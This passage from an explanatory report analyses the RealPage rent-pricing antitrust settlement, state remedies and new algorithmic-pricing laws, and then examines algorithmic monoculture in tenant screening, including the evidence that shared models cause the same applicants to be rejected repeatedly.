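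The decree lasts seven years, although the government can end it after four. During the first five years, the government can ask for stronger measures if the existing ones prove inadequate.

### Competitors' data that landlords enter themselves

The American Antitrust Institute (2026), an advocacy group, objects that the decree lets a landlord enter private data about its competitors. Suppose a landlord, Ann, phones a competitor, Ben, learns what his last five tenants agreed to pay and types the figures into the software. RealPage can use them to recommend what rent Ann should charge, but it cannot train a model on them or share them with another landlord. The institute is therefore mistaken when it says the decree also allows training on such data.

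The exception is still a serious weakness. The Justice Department says recommendations will rely only on public information and an owner's own private data, but the definitions do not fully ensure this. If neighbouring landlords regularly exchanged their rents and each entered the figures, the software could use nearly the same information as before. The exchange might break antitrust law, but enforcement would depend on someone discovering it.

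Calder-Wang and Kim's results for LRO, which relies on manually entered rents, provide evidence for this concern, although their data cannot show whether those rents were private.

The landlords' own decrees partly close this gap. Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments, may not ask competitors for private data, use that data to set rents, or agree with a competitor to use the same software, according to the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026). These rules do not bind landlords that have not settled.

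The institute also worries about the term "Subject Property", which the decree defines as a property that receives rent recommendations. RealPage could argue that the term means all of its clients' buildings together. The ban would then cover only data from buildings outside that group, and RealPage could keep using Ben's signed rents to advise Ann.

A judge would probably reject that reading because it would defeat the purpose of the decree. Under the decree, the court must interpret the terms in a way that restores competition, and can enforce them even where the wording is not "clear and unambiguous". The institute is right that the government should have fixed the definition anyway, since a dispute over it could take years.

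### Whether year-old private data can still align rents

Ann's software could combine old data with new public data to estimate what Ben charges now, even though the old data wouldn't show that he raised his rents last week. Suppose Ben offered discounts last year, so his tenants signed leases for 4 percent less than he advertised. If he now advertises $2,000, the software could estimate that his new tenants pay about $1,920. The rule against using competitors' rents to calculate a market rent prevents this, while the 12-month age limit alone would not, so the rule probably protects renters more than the age limit does.

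A model could also learn the wrong lesson from years when landlords raised rents together. In the earlier example of two identical buildings, a landlord who raised the rent by $30 lost one tenant. If the other building raised its rent by $30 too, each lost only 0.8 of a tenant, because tenants had less reason to move next door. A model trained on data from the second situation might assume that a landlord always loses 0.8:

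| What the model learned from | Tenants lost for each $30 increase | Rent it recommends to both buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Landlords who changed rents separately | 1 | $1,667 |
| Landlords who raised rents together | 0.8 | $1,875 |

The second rent is the one that maximised the two landlords' joint revenue in the earlier example. The model would reach it when set to maximise one building's revenue, without any information about current rents.

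The mistake could also last. At $1,875, the model correctly predicts that each building will have 50 tenants, so nobody would see an error unless one landlord cut its rent and gained more tenants than the model expected.

Year-old private data could therefore help keep rents aligned, although doing so would be harder in practice than in this example. A well-designed model would account for competitors' public rents, and statewide data would include many places where landlords did not move rents together. The decree also allows competitors' private rents only in the renewal model. But it sets no maximum age for that data, so RealPage can train the model on leases from the years when landlords allegedly colluded. The software could also learn the same pattern from a building's own records from those years, which the decree does not restrict.

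The monitor could check for this problem by finding buildings that raised rents when their neighbours did not. If those buildings lost more tenants than the model predicted, the model was probably trained on misleading data.

### Whether the decree changes much

In *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, the law firm Taft calls the federal case "much ado about nothing" and tells landlords they can continue "mostly with business as usual". RealPage seems to agree in part, saying that the settlement would formalise changes it had "already made or planned" and that all its products would remain available.

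But RealPage may have planned those changes because of the lawsuits, so its early start does not make them trivial. Taft says that RealPage must stop training its models on competitors' private data, but it overlooks the exception for older data.

The American Antitrust Institute's more fundamental criticism is that RealPage can still give competing landlords the same pricing rules. In its hypothetical example, the software recommends a 20 percent increase to every landlord in a city. If landlords knew their competitors had received the same advice, each might feel safe raising rents by 10 percent, even if the software used no private data.

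This could happen, but each landlord would still gain by charging a little less than the others, so the plan would work only if they had a reason not to. The old software's guardrails and pricing advisers provided several. Without them, an arbitrary increase would be much harder to sustain.

The Justice Department told the court that the settlement fully resolves its concerns (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). The decree seems to end the main practice the government challenged, the use of one landlord's current private data to set another's rent. Whether rents will fall is much less certain. The estimated effect of coordination was only 1 to 1.5 percent, and some of it may have come from features of shared software that the decree does not restrict.

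The limits on data might also hurt renters when demand falls. In 2009, landlords with pricing software charged less than those without it, perhaps because the software responded sooner to the fall in demand. The institute points out that models trained on old statewide data may be slower to detect a local downturn. RealPage can still use current public data, which should reduce this problem.

The Willow Bridge decree and LivCor's judgment generally forbid outside software trained on competitors' private data, but both make an exception for products that meet the RealPage decree's terms. Other vendors can qualify by certifying that their software meets those terms. The RealPage decree's relatively lenient rule on training could therefore become the industry standard.

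### What state attorneys general can still win

In July 2026, a federal judge in Tennessee limited what five attorneys general can seek from RealPage and the landlords. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that the District of Columbia, Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington can seek fines and injunctions. They cannot pursue claims on behalf of residents, because the renters' class settlements bar those claims.

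Suppose a Maryland renter overpaid by $25 a month for two years, a total of $600. Under the class settlement, she gives up her claim against her landlord for a share of the fund. If Maryland could then recover the same $600 for her, the landlord would pay twice for the same overcharge. A fine is different because the landlord owes it to the state for breaking the law, and the renter could not give up the state's claim. An injunction protects future renters, who were not part of the settlement either.

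Under the ruling, renters who never file a claim receive nothing from the fund but are still bound by the settlement unless they opted out by 22 September 2026. Their attorney general can also no longer recover the money for them.

Fines may still be large enough to matter. Two months after the ruling, the District of Columbia announced $9.3 million in settlements with two more landlords, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*.

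The ruling also helps explain why attorneys general wanted to join RealPage's talks with the renters. If RealPage settles with the class on similar terms, it can argue that the deal bars the states' claims for their residents' losses. If that argument succeeds, a cheap settlement would limit what everyone else could recover.

RealPage argues instead that its federal settlement makes the claims of the states suing it in North Carolina moot, leaving the court nothing to decide. The states disagree, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. RealPage's argument is reasonable where a state wants restrictions that the federal decree already imposes, but weak where a state wants money, because the decree doesn't require RealPage to pay any.

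### How much of their losses renters will recover

The $359.925 million class fund equals about 9.5 percent of the $3.8 billion that the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated renters lost in 2023. That percentage overstates how much of renters' losses the fund covers, because the estimate is for one year and the settlement covers just over seven. The class includes people who rented an apartment in a building licensed to use RealPage's pricing software at any time between 18 October 2018 and 21 November 2025. They qualify even if their landlord has not settled.

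A rough calculation for the whole period assumes that RealPage's programs always covered about 4.2 million apartments and that the monthly overcharge stayed the same for 85 months:

| Estimate of the overcharge | Monthly cost per apartment | Total over 85 months | Fund as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calder-Wang and Kim | $24.90 | $8.9 billion | 4.0% |
| Council of Economic Advisers | $70 | $25.0 billion | 1.4% |

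The fund comes to about $86 per apartment, before any deductions for lawyers' fees and administration. At an overcharge of $24.90 a month, that would repay about three and a half months out of seven years. Individual payments could be higher, because many people who qualify will probably not file a claim. The deadline to file is 29 January 2027, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee.

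A low percentage does not by itself make the settlement unfair. Both estimates assume that landlords coordinated fully, which the renters would have had to prove, and the trial judge had already declined to apply the per se rule. The renters still have a claim against RealPage. But private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses, so the landlords have paid a small fraction of what they might have owed if they had lost at trial.

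### What the new laws restrict

San Francisco's 2024 ban applies only to software that analyses competitors' nonpublic data. Philadelphia and Minneapolis are among the other cities that moved to stop landlords from setting rents with algorithms like RealPage's, according to ProPublica.

New York State passed a broader law in October 2025, which took effect that December. It restricts software that performs a "coordinating function", which means collecting rents or similar information from two or more landlords, processing it and recommending rents or lease terms. A landlord that knowingly or recklessly follows the recommendations can break the law even if it never communicates with another landlord. The definition covers public as well as private data, including historical data and data used for training.

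California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, mainly restricts agreements between companies on using pricing algorithms, in every industry and not just housing. It bars companies from using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and from coercing anyone into adopting the price that such an algorithm recommends. Landlords do not violate the law merely by using the same software, if they chose it independently and remain free to ignore its recommendations.

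The California law also makes antitrust suits easier to start. Plaintiffs suing under the state's antitrust statute must describe a plausible conspiracy, but they need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. This would help renters who cannot get evidence about software until a judge lets their case proceed. It would not have changed the outcome for the renters who sued Yardi in California, because they lost after the judge had seen evidence about the source code.

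The differences are easiest to see by applying the rules to the same software:

| Rule | Uses competitors' public rents | Trains on competitors' year-old private data | Landlords agree to follow its recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealPage decree | Allowed | Allowed, within limits | Not directly covered, but illegal under the Sherman Act |
| San Francisco | Allowed | Probably banned | Depends on the data, but illegal under the Sherman Act |
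| New York | Possibly banned | Banned | Banned |
| California's AB 325 | Allowed without a conspiracy or coercion | Allowed without a conspiracy or coercion | Banned |

Software that complies with the federal decree could still be illegal in New York or San Francisco. RealPage says its products are "configurable to meet evolving legal requirements", which suggests it expects to sell different versions in different places.

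A data ban like San Francisco's is the easiest to enforce, because an inspector can check which data the software uses, but it doesn't stop landlords from coordinating through public data. New York's law covers public data too, but it may also forbid software that only saves landlords the trouble of reading their competitors' listings. California's law targets the conduct closest to what antitrust law has always condemned, but renters must prove an agreement, which is difficult.

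### RealPage's free-speech challenges

RealPage has argued that some of these bans violate the First Amendment. It sued Berkeley, California, over a city ordinance in April 2025 and New York over the state law in November. It argues that a rent recommendation is advice, and that a government cannot forbid a company to give lawful advice to a client. Neither suit had produced a final ruling on that argument by the end of 2025.

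*Sorrell v. IMS Health* gives the company some support. In that 2011 case, the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescription records for marketing, and said that creating and sharing information counts as speech. Governments can answer that the Constitution does not protect speech used to carry out an illegal agreement. For example, a person who phones five landlords to tell them the price they have all agreed to charge is speaking but also helping them fix prices.

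RealPage's argument is strongest against New York's law, which may cover advice based only on public information and given to a landlord who has not entered any agreement. A consultant who read the same listings and recommended a rent would be doing much the same thing. The argument is weaker against a ban on using competitors' private data, which restricts a specific business practice that can harm competition. It would be weakest against California's prohibition on conspiracies, because price fixing is illegal even though the participants must communicate to do it.

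## What happens when many landlords rely on one model

A renter rejected by one landlord can try another, but that helps less if the second landlord uses the same score. *Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same model, so its errors and biases recur across their decisions. Researchers also use the term for models that are only similar, for example because they share training data.

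Landlords can create a monoculture by all buying the same score, without agreeing on anything, whereas the antitrust cases over pricing software depend on an agreement. Monoculture also differs from market concentration. One vendor can dominate a city and still let each landlord choose different criteria, as CoreLogic let landlords do with CrimSAFE. Twenty small vendors may flag the same people if they all buy eviction records from one supplier. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, warn that measures of market concentration are therefore a poor guide to how often the same people are rejected everywhere.

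### Five landlords who each refuse one applicant in five

Suppose the same people apply to five landlords, and each landlord refuses 20 percent of them. If the landlords' decisions are independent, the chance that all five refuse an applicant is 0.2⁵, or 0.032 percent. If all five use the same model and the same minimum score, they refuse the same people, and the chance is 20 percent.

Real markets probably fall somewhere in between. Three of the landlords might share a model while the other two decide independently. Or all five might decide separately but dislike the same record. Suppose a fifth of applicants have an old eviction filing, and each landlord refuses 60 percent of them and 10 percent of everyone else:

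| Situation | Each landlord refuses | All five refuse | Number refused everywhere, per 10,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions | 20% | 0.032% | 3 |
| Three landlords share a model | 20% | 0.8% | 80 |
| Separate decisions, but all dislike eviction filings | 20% | 1.6% | 156 |
| One model and one minimum score | 20% | 20% | 2,000 |

In every row, an auditor who examined one landlord would find a refusal rate of 20 percent, and the average applicant gets one refusal. A shared model concentrates the refusals on fewer people, which helps everyone else. With one model, 80 percent of applicants could rent from any of the five landlords, compared with 33 percent if the landlords decide independently.

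Setting different minimum scores helps only some low-scoring applicants. If five landlords use the same score but set minimums that exclude 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 percent of applicants, all of them still refuse the lowest 10 percent.

Letting landlords make exceptions helps applicants more. In So's experiment, landlords accepted 39 percent of applicants whose reports carried a "high" risk label. If five landlords each made exceptions independently at that rate, all five would refuse only about 8 percent of these applicants. If the software refused them automatically, every one of them would be refused by all five.

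### Evidence that the same people face repeated rejection

No published study seems to have measured how often landlords using the same screening model refuse the same people, so the best evidence comes from hiring.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a company that scores job applicants on how they play online games. The records covered about 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics used 555 models for 1,746 positions. Very few people applied to different employers that used the same model. But the models relied on many of the same games, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for up to 330 days.

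On average, pymetrics declined to recommend 41.8 percent of applications. About 10 percent of the people who applied for four positions got no recommendation for any of them. At the average rate, that share would be about 3 percent if the four decisions were independent and 41.8 percent if they were identical. The models were therefore well short of a complete monoculture, but the same people went without a recommendation more often than chance would explain.

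The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant would have passed at least 52 of them. But an applicant would have needed to try 25 models to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. At a hypothetical fee of $50 per application, 25 applications would cost a renter $1,250 and 10 would cost $500.

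This study does not show that sharing a vendor caused all of the extra rejections. Some applicants may have suited fewer jobs, and Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of their ability. For comparison, they used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large companies, and they found that the companies' decisions looked independent. But the researchers had made the fictional applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ more, so employers' decisions about them would be correlated even without a shared vendor.

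In a laboratory study, *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues isolated the effect of sharing training data. They trained sets of two or three models on German credit records and US census data. In one version, the models in a set learned from the same people, and in the other, they learned from different people drawn from the same source. The error rates were nearly identical, but models that shared training data generally made more of their errors about the same individuals.

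The researchers divided the share of people whom every model failed by the share expected if the models failed independently. The same calculation for the five landlords gives a ratio of 25 when three share a model and 625 when all five do. In the census data, the ratio was higher for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compared only racial groups could miss people whom every model failed.

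Sharing a large general-purpose model had less consistent effects. In tests on photographs, systems built from scratch failed the same people more often than systems built on a shared model. But later work on hiring suggests that newer language models can also cause the same applicants to be rejected repeatedly, and *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links the models' correlated biases to unequal rates of exclusion. Greater accuracy may not solve the problem. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that improvements to commercial models mostly left the pattern of shared failures in place.

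The housing evidence consists largely of individual accounts. In a comment to federal regulators, HOME of Virginia and TechEquity Collaborative (2023) described a mother of three they called Ms. Jones. She had a job, a credit score of 629 and no criminal or adverse rental history. Six apartment complexes refused her, and each kept her application fee. Her housing voucher expired before she could find a home, despite two extensions. The last refusal letter named SafeRent, but nothing shows that the other five complexes used it, so her case does not establish whether reliance on one model caused the refusals.

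### How a more accurate model can lead to worse choices

Monoculture can also harm the organisations that use the model. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for two employers that each hire one person, but the idea also applies to landlords who compare several applicants.

Suppose two landlords each have one vacant apartment, and the same three people apply to both. The landlords choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. They can make their own rankings or both buy a slightly more accurate one from a vendor. In this invented example, each pair of applicants in the wrong order makes a landlord's ranking half as likely, and the vendor's 0.46 times as likely:

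| Ranking | Puts the best applicant first | Best applicant gets neither apartment |
|---|---|---|
| Each landlord's own | 57.1% | 11.6% |
| The vendor's, used by both | 59.8% | 12.7% |

If both landlords use the vendor's ranking and the vendor puts the best applicant last, she loses both apartments. If the landlords ranked applicants separately, the second might choose her even after the first had wrongly passed her over.

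If the three applicants are worth 3, 2 and 1 to a landlord, each landlord gains by buying the vendor's ranking, whatever the other does. But when both buy it, the total value of the tenants they choose is about 0.25 percent lower than if neither had, which leaves both slightly worse off.

The theorem shows that such a loss is possible, not that it is common or large. If the vendor's ranking were accurate enough, both landlords would gain. The result matters less for a landlord who accepts the first applicant above a minimum score, because that landlord doesn't rank applicants.

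A later paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. But total welfare can be high even if the same few people lose out every time.

### When repeated exclusion is unfair

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that large-scale exclusion can be unfair even if the model is accurate overall, according to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023). In their view, a single arbitrary decision does not generally wrong the person it affects. For example, an applicant named Quinn can rent elsewhere if one landlord refuses everyone whose surname begins with Q. But if every landlord in the city buys software that applies the same rule, she cannot rent there at all, and the landlords need a much better reason for refusing her.

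A sensible rule has at least some justification because it serves the landlord's interests. But that may not be enough when the rule shuts people out of most of a city's housing, partly because a home is more important than most things they could lose.

This account of why scale matters is persuasive, but it does not imply that every landlord must give everyone a chance. Five landlords could all be right to refuse someone who has repeatedly damaged apartments. The complaint is much stronger when an applicant's only bad record is a dismissed eviction case or belongs to someone else.

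### The case for one good model

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that critics have exaggerated the danger. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 theorem. The paper's main point is that with 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will go without a job whether employers use one model or ninety. In a calculation like the one with five landlords, separate models appear to exclude fewer people only because the calculation assumes that landlords would then have more apartments to offer.

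That objection is a good reason not to use the calculation to predict how many people will be homeless. In a city with too few apartments, using separate models would mostly change which people go without one. But the calculation still describes how refusals are distributed among individuals, and each refusal can cost a renter a fee and use up several days of the limited time before a voucher expires.

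Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that monoculture would exclude the same people year after year, because a decent model would respond to new qualifications or recent performance. But a renter's record can stay bad long after her behaviour has improved, because a vendor can report an eviction case for seven years and a conviction for longer, and most renters' on-time payments never reach their credit files.

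Separate models are unfair in a different way, because they favor renters who can afford more applications. A renter who can pay ten fees gets ten chances at approval, compared with two for a renter who can pay only two. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023), by Peng and Garg, found that when decision-makers all use the same model, they select less-preferred applicants, but the outcome depends less on how many applications each person submits.

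The best practical argument for one model is that it is easier to correct. The Markup cites an estimate that there are 2,000 background-screening companies, and HOME of Virginia and TechEquity Collaborative point out that fixing a mistake at one does not fix it at the others. With a single vendor, a renter would have to dispute a mistake only once, and researchers looking for racial bias would have only one model to test.

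Improving a widely used model can also help the people it serves worst. *Credit Scores* (2024) found that a common credit score was less accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers, and that a machine-learning alternative improved accuracy most for them. The study was about loans, but many landlords use ordinary credit scores too. If a flawed score stays in use, its mistakes affect the same groups wherever lenders or landlords rely on it.

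Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining several models into one. In simulations with 1,000 job candidates, employers chose best when they all used the average of many independent assessments. They did almost as well with separate assessments, and worst with a single ordinary model. A tenant-screening vendor could combine credit, rent payments, bank transactions and references from earlier landlords, though collecting these would cost more than buying a credit file.

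### Which conditions favour one model or many

Separate models are better when they make different mistakes and none is much less accurate than the shared model would be. They can also help vendors learn how reliably people with old eviction filings pay rent. Vendors can learn this only if some landlords accept such applicants, which may never happen if every landlord uses the same model. Hedden and Raghavan consider this lack of experimentation perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture, although a single model could also provide this information if it occasionally recommended applicants about whom there is little evidence.

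One model is better than several when it is substantially more accurate, independent researchers can test it, and a correction quickly reaches every landlord. Landlords also need to be willing to make exceptions. Otherwise, a model that is right about 95 percent of applicants could leave many of the other 5 percent rejected wherever they apply.

Tenant screening often lacks the advantages of either arrangement. There are many vendors, so an applicant may have to correct the same error several times. But vendors often buy records from the same suppliers, so their mistakes are not independent. Splitting a large vendor into five would not help Ms. Jones much if all five used the same data and ignored her voucher. Requiring suppliers to send corrections to every vendor that bought the record would probably help more.

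### Records that would reveal the harm

To measure repeated refusals, a researcher would need to follow the same applicants from one landlord to the next. The necessary records exist, but different companies hold them:

| Record | Why it matters | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Each applicant's results at different landlords | Shows whether the same people get bad results repeatedly | Each vendor, for its own customers |
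| Model version, settings and minimum score | Shows whether the landlords really used the same rule | The vendor, and partly the landlord |
| Final decision and any override | Shows whether a bad result led to a refusal | The landlord, and sometimes the vendor |
| Disputes and corrected records | Show whether an error caused the bad results | Vendors and their data suppliers |
| Race and voucher status | Show which groups the refusals affect | Sometimes nobody |

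SafeRent could have searched its more than 18,000 low-scoring Massachusetts applications for people who scored too low at several properties, but to count refusals it would also have needed to know what each landlord decided.

The simplest test is to compare the number of people whom every landlord refused with the number expected from each landlord's refusal rate if their decisions were unrelated. But a higher number than expected would not prove that a shared model was at fault. In the earlier table, landlords who decided separately all disliked eviction filings, so the number of people refused everywhere was 49 times the expected number.

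Corrected errors would provide better evidence. Suppose a vendor attributed a stranger's conviction to each of 500 applicants and later removed it. A researcher could rerun their old applications without the conviction, using the same model version and minimum score. If the recommendations changed from "decline" to "accept" at several landlords, the shared error caused the original "decline" recommendations, and the researcher could use the landlords' decisions to count how many homes the applicants lost because of it.

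Vendors have little reason to volunteer these records. Pymetrics let outside researchers use its data without keeping a veto over their findings, but Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other companies from doing the same. They recommend that government agencies use their investigative powers to get such data, and that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access. In housing, an agency would probably have to collect records from several vendors and match the applicants itself, because no vendor sees the outcome when a renter applies to a landlord that uses a competitor. The agency would also need strict privacy rules, because a file listing every landlord who had refused someone could become a screening product.
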